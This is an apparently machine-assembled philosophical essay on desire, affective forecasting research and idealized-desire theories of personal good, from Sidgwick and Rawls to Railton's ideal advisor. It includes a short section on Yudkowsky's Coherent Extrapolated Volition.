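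Another explanation is that people overlook how well they adapt. After something bad happens, people find excuses and compensations, mostly without noticing. Gilbert and Wilson call these habits the psychological immune system, and they call our failure to account for them immune neglect. Among the Texas voters, Richards's supporters expected their opinion of Bush to stay the same if he won, but a month later it had improved from 2.9 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Bush had not taken office yet, so he could not have won them over by governing well.

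If immune neglect is real, people should fail to predict how much better they will feel when a bad event is easy to explain away. Gilbert and colleagues tested this with 143 female students and an invented news story about a baby who died when a playpen collapsed. In one version, the parents had bought the playpen for a dollar at a garage sale and the babysitter was watching soap operas. In the other, everyone had been careful. The researchers reasoned that readers would find the death less threatening if they could blame someone for it.

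Students who read only a summary predicted that both stories would upset them about equally, raising their distress by 2.2 and 2.4 points on a nine-point scale. Among those who read a full story, distress rose by 0.1 points when somebody was to blame and 1.3 when nobody was. The researchers expected this pattern, but only 29 students read a full story, and the difference between these two increases barely reached statistical significance. The evidence that people overestimated their distress is much stronger than the evidence about why they did.

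Wilson and Gilbert apply the same idea to decisions that people can't undo. Someone who can't return a sweater has every reason to learn to like it, while someone who can return it keeps wondering whether to. People are therefore often happier with a final choice, yet many will pay more for the option to return what they buy. If they want that option because they think it will make them happier with the sweater, they are miswanting the option.

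People adapt to good events too. Wilson and Gilbert argue that a student who unexpectedly gets an A will think about little else at first, then find reasons for it, and then come to see it as normal. In one of their experiments, students in a library received a card with a dollar coin attached. Five minutes later, they were in a better mood if the text on the card made it hard to work out why they had been given the money. Other students predicted that people would be in a better mood if the text made the reason easy to work out.

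### Choosing next week's snack while hungry

People also tend to assume that they will go on wanting what they want now, which economists call projection bias. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) demonstrates this clearly with food. The researchers offered 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered in a week. The employees could choose fruit or something less healthy, such as a Mars bar or crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. Each knew whether the snack would arrive after lunch or in the late afternoon.

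Employees' hunger when they chose a snack for the following week affected their choice, even though it was a poor reason to prefer one snack over another. Among those who would receive their snack after lunch, 26% of those who chose after lunch ordered junk food, compared with just over 40% of those who chose while hungry. Among those who would receive it in the late afternoon, the figures were 56% and 78%. Whether or not they were hungry when they chose, more employees ordered junk food for the late afternoon than for after lunch, so they did take their future hunger into account, but not enough.

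In 2003 the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin expressed this idea in a simple formula:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

An α of 0 means the person predicts perfectly, and an α of 1 means the person assumes that nothing will change. We can roughly estimate α from the Amsterdam figures if we treat the share of people choosing junk food as a measure of its appeal. That share was 78% among people who were hungry and expected to be hungry, and 26% among people who were full and expected to be full. Among people who were full but expected to be hungry, it would have been 78% if they had predicted perfectly, but it was 56%. Their error was 22 of the 52 points between the two states, so α was about 0.4. For people who were hungry but expected to be full, α was about a third.

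When Read and van Leeuwen returned a week later, they let everyone choose again. Depending on the group, between 62% and 82% of those who had ordered fruit now took junk food, while very few switched to fruit. The researchers argue that this shift, though large, was not an error of prediction. Many of the people who switched had been just as hungry when they ordered as when the snack arrived, so they could tell from their own appetites what they would want. They seem to have known that they would want the chocolate but hoped that they would eat the apple, in which case an accurate forecast would have told them nothing new.

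### Whether the questions caused the error

In the tenure and election studies, the researchers asked forecasters to imagine an event and predict how happy they would be in general. They later asked people how happy they were in general, without mentioning the event. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that this difference produced much of the bias. They thought that most forecasters misread the question and predicted how they would feel *about* the event when they thought of it.

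To test this, Levine and colleagues asked people to predict and later report both kinds of feeling, once about an election result and once about an exam grade. People accurately predicted their feelings about the event. They overestimated only when they predicted their feelings in general and later reported them without any mention of the event. They overestimated less when the researchers clarified the question. *Using emotion to guide decisions* notes that Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis of earlier research also supports this distinction.

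Gilbert and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 1998, replying that forecasters who forget how seldom they will think about an event are making a real mistake about the future. They were right, provided that the forecasters understood the question. Suppose I ask how your holiday will be if it rains, and you tell me how you feel about rain. You have answered a different question, so your answer isn't a false prediction about your holiday.

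Wilson and Gilbert responded to Levine's group more fully in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013). They argued that the group had overlooked many studies without this flaw, misclassified others in the meta-analysis, and run new experiments that were themselves flawed. The result with the playpen story, for instance, can't easily be explained by the students' minds wandering, because they rated their feelings almost immediately after reading it. Levine's group replied that the impact bias was both dead and alive, like Schrödinger's cat.

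Later work by Heather Lench, Levine and colleagues partly settles the dispute. In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (2019), they followed more than 600 students who were waiting for an exam grade and about 700 Americans before and after the 2016 presidential election. People were fairly good at predicting how intensely they would feel about the result. They were worse at predicting how often they would feel that way and what their general mood would be.

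This is close to what Wilson and Gilbert mean by focalism, and it can still lead to bad decisions. A couple may correctly predict that a new kitchen will delight them whenever they notice it, but fail to foresee that after a few months they will hardly notice it. If they borrow heavily because they expect that delight, they will have made a mistake, even though they were right about how noticing the kitchen would feel.

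The wording of the German survey, at least, avoids Levine's objection, because it asked future home owners how satisfied they would be with their lives in five years without asking them to imagine owning a home. They still overestimated how satisfied they would be, though we can't be sure the house was the reason.

Reviewers still disagree about how to summarize the evidence. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls it too simple to say that people generally mispredict the intensity of their emotions, since some studies find overestimates, some find underestimates and some find accurate predictions. A November 2025 review by the Happier Lives Institute concludes that people often overestimate how much a future event will affect their happiness. These positions are compatible, because people seem to predict fairly well how they will feel about something while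 they are thinking about it, but to overestimate how much it will change their lives.

### Wanting without liking

Even someone who predicted perfectly what she would enjoy could want things she would not enjoy, if wanting does not depend on expecting enjoyment. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have spent decades gathering evidence that the brain produces wanting and liking through partly separate mechanisms.

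Berridge and Robinson needed a way to measure liking in animals that did not rely on what the animals tried to get. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. The researchers destroyed almost all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube-feeding. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as before, which suggests that they still liked sugar but no longer wanted it.

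Berridge and other colleagues later found the reverse in mice with a genetic mutation that raised their dopamine levels. These mice ran to a sweet reward faster than normal mice and were harder to distract, but their faces showed no more pleasure when they tasted it. The researchers could increase signs of liking by stimulating certain small areas of the brain with opioids.

In 1993 Robinson and Berridge used this distinction to explain addiction. They proposed that repeated doses of a drug make the wanting system more sensitive, so that the sight of a syringe or a familiar street corner triggers a stronger craving each time, while the pleasure stays the same or fades. Frankfurt's unwilling addict could then crave the drug more than anything else in his life, even while correctly foreseeing that it would give him very little pleasure.

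These findings are a problem for Mill's view that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact. They also affect the argument that treats a desire as an appearance of value. If dopamine alone can strengthen a craving without the drug feeling any better to the addict, the strength of the craving is poor evidence of how good the drug is. On that argument, learning where a craving comes from could stop it from counting as evidence, much as a tomato's looking red stops being evidence that it is red once we learn that a red lamp is lighting it.

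Heathwood's theory, which counts only desires that involve genuine attraction, is harder to test against these results. Berridge and Robinson describe wanting as making its object attractive and hard to ignore, so Heathwood probably can't exclude it the way he excludes the urge of Quinn's man to turn on radios. If he counts it, he has to say that satisfying a craving benefits the addict even when the drug gives him no pleasure. He could accept this, since he never claimed that the good consists in pleasure. But his theory would lose some support from common sense, because one reason we readily believe that people benefit from getting what attracts them is that they usually enjoy it.

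Wanting can be a good guide even when it does not follow expected pleasure. In a 2013 experiment, Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, taught rats that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to keep away from it. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted that water as anything but disgusting. If they had relied on memory to predict the taste, they would have stayed away, but a rat that needs salt enjoys it, so wanting guided them better than memory would have.

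Most of this evidence concerns food, drugs and the cues that go with them. Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish this kind of wanting from a considered desire for a goal, such as tenure or a pension. We can conclude that a strong desire is not always a sign of future enjoyment, but not that people's plans for their lives are cravings of the same kind.

### Asking someone who has already done it

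If imagination is unreliable, people could ask others how things turned out for them. Gilbert calls this surrogation, because the other person stands in for one's future self. In *New Podcast Release*, an interview by the philosophers Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, Gilbert says that the many methods psychologists have tried for improving people's forecasts have either failed or worked only in narrow areas. He thinks surrogation works much better.

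In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues tested whether people predict their feelings about an event better from information about it or from another person's reaction to it. Young women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and profile, while others learned only how much the previous woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's predictions were much more accurate. In a larger second experiment, students predicted how they would feel after another student had evaluated them, and again they did better if they knew only how somebody else had felt. Yet most people thought information about the event itself would be more useful.

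The Dartmouth's *Decision-making process is often flawed, prof. says* (2009) reports a lecture in which Gilbert said that, in many areas of life, one random person's experience can beat your own best guess "by a factor of two". How widely this holds depends on how much people differ. Suppose people's enjoyment of a film typically varies by 1 point around the average on a ten-point scale. One stranger's rating will then typically miss yours by about 1.4 points, because both of you may differ from the average, and the average rating of a large audience will miss by about 1. If your own guess typically misses by 2 points, the stranger's rating is more accurate. But if enjoyment varies by 3 points, the stranger's rating will miss by about 4.2 and the audience's by 3, so your own guess is more accurate than either.

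Students at one university who spend five minutes with the same man probably react in fairly similar ways. It is less clear that surrogation would work for a marriage. Sobel's young woman can't ask anyone what it is like to be married to her high-school sweetheart, though she could ask other people who married at eighteen. Gilbert points out that people consult reviews before choosing a restaurant, but think they are too unusual to learn much from others about marrying, having children or moving to Cincinnati. He thinks they exaggerate their uniqueness, and he may be right, but we can't tell from the speed dates how much they exaggerate it.

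According to Lambert in *Pleasure by Proxy*, Gilbert warns that the other person's experience must be recent, because people remember past happiness badly and are reliable mainly about how happy they are now. The employee with the pension form should therefore talk to people who are seventy today, including some who saved and some who didn't. She should also remember that the two groups may differ in ways other than their pensions.

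### When a wrong forecast makes a desire mistaken

Wilson and Gilbert assume in their 2003 review that people who ask about their future really want to know how happy they will be, so someone who asks whether she will marry is really asking whether she will be happy. Gilbert also told Singer and de Lazari-Radek that he is a hedonist. If happiness were the only thing people wanted for its own sake, they would want something too much whenever they overestimated how happy it would make them.

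But Benjamin and colleagues found that people often choose what they think will make them less happy, and few of them call this a mistake. Suppose two assistant professors want tenure, one because she thinks she would be miserable without it and the other so that she can finish a dictionary of a dying language. If we show them how content people are after being denied tenure, the first has good reason to want it less. The second has no reason to change her mind, because she has learned nothing about whether the dictionary will get finished.

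The same is true of the Texas voters. Most of Richards's supporters presumably wanted her to be governor because of what they thought she would do for the state. They were wrong about how they would feel a month after she lost, but that doesn't show they were wrong to want her to win. On a desire theory, Bush's victory frustrated their desire even if they were cheerful by December. Gilbert mentions in the same interview that parents' moment-to-moment happiness is lower when they are with their children. Having a child to get more pleasant afternoons is therefore a mistake, though a parent who wanted to bring up a child may have got exactly that.

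Most people's reasons are more mixed than this, and they may not know which reasons matter most. We could ask the first assistant professor whether she would still want tenure if she knew she would be happy without it. But her answer would itself be a prediction of what she would want after learning something she does not yet believe.

Errors about future *desires* don't have this limitation. The Amsterdam employees who ordered chocolate while hungry, to eat after lunch, partly misjudged what they would want when it came. On Heathwood's theory, a chocolate bar adds nothing to a person's good if she no longer wants it when it arrives. She has made a mistake about her own good even if she never considered how happy the chocolate would make her.

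## What a person would want with full information

An employee who orders chocolate for next week while hungry would often order something else if she could foresee how she would feel when it arrived. The standard revision to the definition of good, the idealized-desire view, therefore defines what is good for people as what they would desire under improved conditions, such as full information. The actual-desire view defines it by the desires they have now, including mistaken ones.

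This fits the way people usually doubt their own desires. As Railton notes in *Moral Realism* (1986), someone who wants something but wonders whether it is good for her typically feels that she knows too little about it or about herself, or suspects that a few striking features have captivated her. She would worry less if she learned that she would still want to want it after seeing everything clearly, and more if she learned that she would not, even if she went on wanting it.

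Defenders of the idealized-desire view disagree about what the improved conditions are. Their versions also differ in how well they handle the four kinds of bad desire: those that rest on a false belief, those that rest on a bad forecast, those whose satisfaction frustrates other desires, and those that the person disowns.

### A perfect forecast

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, starts from Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires. The obvious objection is that people often desire what they know is bad for them on the whole, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. Sidgwick says this happens because they foresee the bad effects but do not "fore-feel" them. Suppose the man with the cherry pie knows about his allergy. He wants the pie tonight with a strength of 5, but eating it will frustrate desires he will have tomorrow, with a combined strength of 12. If the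 thought of tomorrow moves him tonight with a strength of only 3, he will eat the pie without making any factual mistake.

Sidgwick at first sets such effects aside and considers only the thing desired. The thing itself may still disappoint, so he concludes that desire picks out only "apparent good". A desire can also be too weak for how good its object is, because prudent people learn to stop longing for things they can't bring about, such as fine weather, without thinking them any less good. He therefore suggests that a thing is desirable to the degree that a person would desire it if they thought they could get it and perfectly foresaw what having it would be like.

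This definition corrects false beliefs about the thing and bad forecasts of it, but it ignores side effects. A glass of champagne that tastes as expected is desirable by this standard, even if it causes a hangover. Sidgwick therefore includes consequences when he defines a person's "good on the whole". He rejects later regret as the test because some ways of living change what people want. A man may come to prefer a lesser good to a greater one and live "the life of a contented pig" until his death without regret, and we think this makes his life worse. So Sidgwick defines a person's future good on the whole as what they would desire and seek *now* if they accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, all the consequences of every course open to them. By this definition, the man with the pie would feel the full 12 tonight and would not eat it.

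Heathwood's way of counting desires leads to the same conclusion about the pie, but it includes the desires a person will actually have later. A theory that adds up satisfied desires therefore has trouble with the cravings that Parfit's harmless drug creates. Under Sidgwick's definition, what matters is what you would want today after vividly imagining life on the drug, and most people would presumably still refuse it. The definition is less helpful to someone who has already become the contented pig, because his present desires have changed too.

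Sidgwick grants that this definition is intelligible and makes a person's good a matter of actual or hypothetical fact, without any "dictate of Reason". But he thinks common sense gives the calm desire for one's own good an authority over conflicting desires. When champagne tempts me, my good is both what I would want if I had more imagination and what reason tells me to pursue. He therefore prefers to define my good as what I would desire if my desires were in harmony with reason and I had only my own existence to consider.

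The choice between these definitions matters for Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who knows what the next dose will be like. If his craving is still his strongest desire after he has imagined everything, the factual definition implies that the dose is good for him on the whole. A definition that requires harmony with reason can avoid this, but only with an account of what reason requires, which naturalists hoped to do without. Later naturalists mostly developed the factual definition, which Sidgwick had passed over.

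### A rational plan of life

Rawls took up Sidgwick's idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In the passage Heathwood quotes, a person's good depends on their most rational long-term plan of life. To find this plan, the person considers everything relevant, imagines living out each possible plan, and works out which one would best realize their "more fundamental desires".

Because Rawls evaluates plans instead of single objects, his version accounts for conflicts between desires. A woman who wants to be a surgeon has to imagine not only performing operations but also the years of training and having children later or not at all. A plan that satisfies one of her desires by frustrating several others is a poor plan. Rawls's version also applies to people who have never formed one of Parfit's global preferences, because it depends only on the choice they would make after reflecting.

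Rawls's definition can also give the right answer about the unwilling addict, provided that the wish to be free of the drug is more fundamental than the craving. The craving may be stronger, so strength can't make the wish more fundamental. Perhaps it is more fundamental because so many of the addict's other aims depend on his giving up the drug, in which case Rawls's answer comes close to Perry's and depends on how we count aims.

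Careful reflection need not make anyone's aims more impressive. If the man who counts blades of grass still wants to do this above all else after reflecting, the best plan for him includes a lot of counting. Heathwood sees no reason why full and vivid information should always extinguish such desires. He suspects that people who expect it to are assuming that informed people would stop wanting whatever isn't worth having, which would put a judgement of value back into the definition.

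### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt used psychological research to try to explain how facts change desires. He calls the process "cognitive psychotherapy", though it isn't a school of therapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. For example, a smoker who has known the statistics for years might picture herself struggling for breath on the stairs every time she reaches for a cigarette.

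Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process or result from it, and irrational if it would not survive. He then proposes a reforming definition that replaces "good" with "rationally desired". A rational desire is simply one that is not irrational, so two people can rationally want opposite things, and someone who lacks a rational desire is not necessarily mistaken.

Brandt's process must rely only on reflection. A therapist may tell a smoker what cigarettes do to her lungs, but may not call smoking disgusting, pay her to stop, put her into a relaxed state or use a doctor's prestige to influence her. Brandt excludes these methods because each could pass on somebody's values along with the facts. Defining "good" as "rationally desired" would then rely on the very idea it was meant to replace.

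Brandt's evidence that facts can change desires came from treatments that work partly by confronting patients with facts. Sennett thinks Brandt was not justified in singling out the facts. If a treatment also uses praise and relaxation, its success doesn't show that the facts would have worked alone.

If the process does work, it should remove most desires that rest on false beliefs. It should also remove many that rest on bad forecasts, as long as the relevant information includes what getting the desired thing would be like. It does less to resolve conflicts between desires. Picturing tomorrow's nausea might only weaken the desire for the pie. That desire and the desire to feel well would then both be rational, and the test gives no way to choose which to satisfy.

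Brandt's definition does worst with desires that people disown. He accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in early life that nothing can extinguish them, and that his definition counts these as rational. Sennett applies this to an alcoholic who still can't control his drinking after losing his job, family and friends. If no amount of vivid information changes his desire to drink, the desire is rational by this definition. Sennett suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that such information doesn't change. This would avoid calling the alcoholic's desire rational, but it might also mean that a mother's desire for her children to flourish is not part of her good, since thinking about the facts may not change that desire either.

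### What we would desire to desire

David Lewis revived Russell's idea that the good is what we desire to desire, and gave people's attitudes to their own desires a central place. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) begins with the schema that a thing of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. We learn very little from the schema until we know what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

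According to Lewis, as Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?*, to value a thing is to desire to desire it. The ideal conditions for judging its value are those of the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it. "We" are the people who share the relevant dispositions, and if hardly anyone shares them, a speaker who calls something valuable may be speaking only for himself. A woman wondering whether a quiet life in the country is a value for her should imagine it as fully as she can, including the winters, and see whether she then wants to want it.

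Unlike Brandt, Lewis has a direct answer to the case of the unwilling addict. The addict is thoroughly acquainted with heroin and does not desire to desire it, so heroin isn't a value for him, however strong his craving. Frankfurt's doctor seems to be a counterexample, because he does desire to desire the drug. A defender of Lewis could exclude him by counting only people who want to have a desire for its own sake, since the doctor wants the craving only as a means.

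Imaginative acquaintance mainly corrects bad forecasts. It corrects a false belief only where the belief would make someone imagine the wrong thing, as when the man who doesn't know about his allergy imagines eating the pie without the nausea. It also doesn't resolve conflicts between values, and Nolan notes that Lewis declined to say how to balance one value against another. If the woman finds that she values both country life and a career she can pursue only in a city, she still doesn't know where to live.

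Lewis calls his theory naturalistic because it reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. People can still be wrong about what is valuable, since they can imagine a thing badly or not at all. Lewis says his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been valuable if we had been disposed to value different things, but that it comes "too close for comfort".

Lewis also thought that when we investigate values, we ignore the possibility that they differ from what we are disposed to value. He thought his theory explains why, because it implies that they can't differ. Svavarsdóttir (2020) objects in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* that someone can care a great deal about having spotless surroundings and still doubt that spotlessness has much value. Lewis could answer that this person may not *want* to care so much. But if she has imagined a messier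 life and still wants to care, her doubt seems intelligible. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis hasn't defended his theory as an analysis of our ordinary concept of value, and suggests that its supporters could present it as a reform of that concept.

### Griffin's caviar

All this information and imagination can change a person so much that what they want for themselves no longer suits the person they used to be. In a passage that Heathwood quotes, the philosopher James Griffin says that if he fully appreciated every possible object of desire, he would want many different things. Suppose one of them is caviar. "You would do me no favour by giving me caviar now", he writes, unless it was part of some training for his palate. He has to learn to like caviar before he can benefit from it, and his better-informed self has already learned. A theory that defines his good as whatever he would want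 for himself if he were informed therefore implies that giving him caviar now benefits him, even though he dislikes it.

In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) describes a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self would like a hard problem to work on, which would be of little use to the labourer. Railton mentions that a fully informed person wants no more information for himself, because there is none left to get. If a person's good were whatever his informed self wants for himself, nobody could ever benefit from learning anything.

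Sidgwick can perhaps avoid this, because he asks people to predict their own state when they get the thing, and Griffin could correctly predict that he would dislike the caviar. But it is hard to fully imagine what an experienced eater likes about caviar without starting to feel some of the attraction.

Railton's solution uses two versions of the same person: A, the actual person, and A+, who has full information. We ask A+ what he would want himself to want, or to seek, if he were in A's condition and circumstances. Philosophers call A+ an ideal advisor. Griffin's advisor may love caviar, but he knows that the actual Griffin does not, so he would probably recommend something else.

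### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton illustrates this with Lonnie, who feels miserable while travelling in a foreign country. Lonnie wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which is common among tourists and hard to detect by introspection. Milk is difficult to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with the homesickness.

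Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of his body, mind, history and circumstances, and of the laws of nature. He makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means. He knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, what each drink would do to him, how distasteful he would find clear liquids, and what would happen if he went on as he is. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus would want himself, if he were in Lonnie's place, to want clear liquids rather than milk, or at least to act as if he wanted them. So clear liquids are good for Lonnie, even though he wants milk.

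What Lonnie-Plus would want sounds like a strange sort of fact, since he doesn't exist. Railton answers by comparing Lonnie's good to sweetness. When sugar tastes sweet to someone, the sweetness depends on ordinary facts about the sugar, the taster and the situation, which Railton calls a "reduction basis". The reduction basis for Lonnie's good includes his tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, the effects of continued dehydration and the drinks available nearby. Railton holds that Lonnie has an objective interest in clear liquids because of these facts, not because of an imaginary advisor's wishes. They are natural facts, and they don't depend on anyone's opinion.

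He compares this with radioactive decay. Suppose an ideally informed physicist would assign a one-in-five chance to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The physical facts explain why she would give that figure, but her judgment doesn't explain why the chance is one in five. In the same way, Lonnie's interest explains what his advisor would want for him, and not the reverse.

This seems to move Railton somewhat away from the original idea of defining good by desire. Sobel said a proper desire theory must hold that desire makes things good, but on the physics comparison, the advisor's wants only reflect what is already the case. Desire still plays a part, though, because dehydration counts against the milk only because of how facts like this would affect what someone with Lonnie's make-up would want for himself. Someone whose informed self was indifferent to feeling ill would have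 different interests, even if milk affected his stomach in the same way.

Railton also tries to show that objective interests can explain how people fare. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, wants clear liquids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie stays listless. On Railton's account, both men did what they wanted, but Tad did better because his wants better matched his interests. Someone might object that physiology can explain all of this without reference to anyone's good. Railton answers that chemists can still use valence to explain how substances combine, even though physics explains valence. He also thinks people tend to learn, though not reliably, what is good for them from the results of acting on their wants.

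However, this example is an easy one for the account. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) notes that clear liquids are good for Lonnie only as a means to health, and doubts that the account works as well for things good for their own sake, such as listening to music. We can learn from physiology which drink will cure Lonnie, but we also need to know that his informed self would want him to be well.

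Railton thinks there are definite answers to questions about what a person would want with full information, because we often know how a small change in belief would change someone's desires. If Lonnie learned what the milk would do to him, he would no longer want his craving to prevail. We might get from Lonnie to Lonnie-Plus by many such steps, although Railton admits that assuming their order makes no difference is a "big 'if'". Lonnie-Plus might also find several options equally good, and then Lonnie would have more than one best option.

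The account handles Lonnie's false belief about his condition and would also handle mistaken predictions, since the advisor knows how Lonnie will respond to everything he might drink. It also allows for conflicts, because Railton lets the advisor distinguish the considerations in favor of a thing from what he wants on balance. The taste of the cherry pie can therefore be *a* good for the allergic man even though not eating it is *the* good.

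Desires that people disown are harder to handle. The advisor considers what he would want himself to want, so he may well side with the unwilling addict against his craving. If the addict would still reject the craving with full information, satisfying it is not part of his good, unless there is another reason to satisfy it, such as avoiding a dangerous withdrawal. But the addict's present wish to be free of the drug doesn't settle the question, since a fully informed version of him might not share it. An informed version of the willing addict might even want him to stay addicted. Railton accepts that some people may have objective interests in things the rest of us find repulsive. He would rather criticize cruelty as immoral than deny that a cruel pleasure could ever be good for the person who enjoys it.

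### The general form

We can write all these definitions in the same form:

x is good for S if and only if V, after process P with information I, would want x for T.

S is the person whose good we want to know, V is whoever wants something, and T is the person V wants it for. On the actual-desire view, V and T are both S, with no process and no added information.

| | Whose desires (V) | Information (I) | Process (P) | For whom (T) |
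|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | The person's present desires, corrected | All consequences of every open course | Foreseeing and adequately imagining them | The person as corrected |
| Rawls | The person's more fundamental desires | The relevant facts, including what each plan would be like | Careful reflection on plans | The person as corrected |
| Brandt | Desires that survive or result from the process | Relevant available facts | Repeated, vivid representation | The person as corrected |
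| Lewis | "Ours", or only the speaker's | What the thing is like | Full imaginative acquaintance | Ourselves (we want to *want* x) |
| Railton | The ideal advisor's | Everything about the person and their situation | Perfect reasoning from the actual person's position | The actual person |

Shemmer shows why giving a person full information is not enough. They might be unable to understand it, so the process may have to make them more intelligent. They might also need experience. To choose well between two films, for example, you need to know how each would affect you, and perhaps only someone who had seen both could know that. Each such improvement makes V a better judge but also less like S, so it matters a great deal whether V is choosing for V or for S. Critics can also ask why V should care about S at all when the two are so different.

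### What humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the same approach to everyone at once. He asked what goal we should give an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, and proposed that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and "were more the people we wished we were".

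Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside it. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, so handing him box A does not really help him. Knowing more would correct mistakes like Fred's, and thinking faster would let people notice better ways of getting what they want.

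The clause about the people we wished we were deals with desires that people disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. The AI should therefore not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. Brandt's process might have left the hatred in place, but Yudkowsky makes Fred's wish to be a better person part of the process.

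Growing up further together means that the AI should work out what people would want if they thought things over while influencing one another, rather than each alone. It should act only where many people's improved wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote.

Yudkowsky thought that, in building such an AI, choosing this goal would be easier than designing a framework for the AI's goals that would not automatically lead it to wipe out the human species. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might end up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He also worried about how far the process might take people from their present selves. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant, improved selves would prize cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He says this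 may not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop people from destroying what there is. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too unpredictable or contradictory, then instead of guessing, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

Yudkowsky wanted people to be even more cautious with one another. He thought a friend should work out your volition only as far as you would readily agree with the result, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering in others' lives to help them. On this view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his answer.

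## Objections to defining good by corrected desires

Fred may reject his friend's account of what he would want if he knew more. If things have value whether or not anyone wants them, extra knowledge should matter because it would make Fred a better judge of that value. A desire theorist can't give this explanation, because on a desire theory nothing is good for Fred until some desire makes it so. So it is not obvious why the desires he would have if he knew more should count for more than the ones he has.

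### Why correct desires at all

The philosopher David Enoch pressed this point in his 2005 article "Why Idealize?", using an analogy that Sobel sets out. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a good battery makes the watch more likely to be right. But if the reading on your watch determined the time, it would be correct even if the battery were dying, and a new battery wouldn't make it more accurate. Enoch thinks that giving people information is like replacing the battery. It makes sense if their desires are a way of detecting what is good for them, but seems to have no point if their desires make things good.

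Enoch concludes that desire theorists face a dilemma. It is natural for them to define good by actual desires, but he thinks this gives hopelessly wrong answers. Heathwood, who defends uncorrected desires, would deny that. Corrected desires give better answers, but that seems to be the theorists' only reason for preferring them. Enoch doesn't think this reason is enough, because people could in principle devise many theories to fit the answers they already believe, and so need some other ground for choosing one.

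Lewis had appealed to ordinary practice. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and then we trust our desires more. Enoch replies that we do this because we believe, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value and that imagination helps us detect them. If he is right, we treat informed desires as evidence of value, as Mill did on the perceptual reading of his proof.

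Sobel answers that the independent fact information helps people detect is what an option would be like for them, not whether it is valuable. He describes a test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The testers might clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They take these precautions to help her find out what each flavour is like for her. They need no opinion about which flavour she ought to like, and could run the test without knowing which one she was eating. Similarly, a woman who is wrong about what a marriage would be like wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get. Sobel adds that anyone trying to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose full information, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

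This explains well why a desire theorist should care about information, but ice cream is a favourable example. A referee suggested to Sobel that the taster wanted a flavour she would enjoy all along, in which case she learns from the test only the means to an end she already has. Donald Hubin uses this idea to avoid correcting desires. When people are disappointed to get what they thought they wanted, he takes the disappointment as a sign that they never wanted it for its own sake. His account works for the taster, but less well for a man who has no interest in children and would love being a father, since information would give him a new aim.

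Sobel's explanation also supports less correction than some theorists want. It justifies giving people an accurate idea of their options. Yudkowsky proposed removing hatreds that people would rather not have, but Sobel's explanation doesn't justify that, because a man can hate his enemy while having a perfectly accurate idea of him.

Enoch also argues that correcting desires defeats the purpose of a desire theory. Railton wanted a person's good to be something the person could find attractive, and Enoch takes this to mean the actual person, not an imaginary advisor. Sobel replies that if he would like butter pecan ice cream on trying it, it already suits him, even if he doesn't want it now. Parents who say "try it, you might like it" are appealing to their child's own taste. Actual desires can also feel more foreign than informed ones. Frankfurt's unwilling addict feels that his craving is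 not his own, while few visitors who ask a local where to eat worry that they will end up with a desire that isn't theirs.

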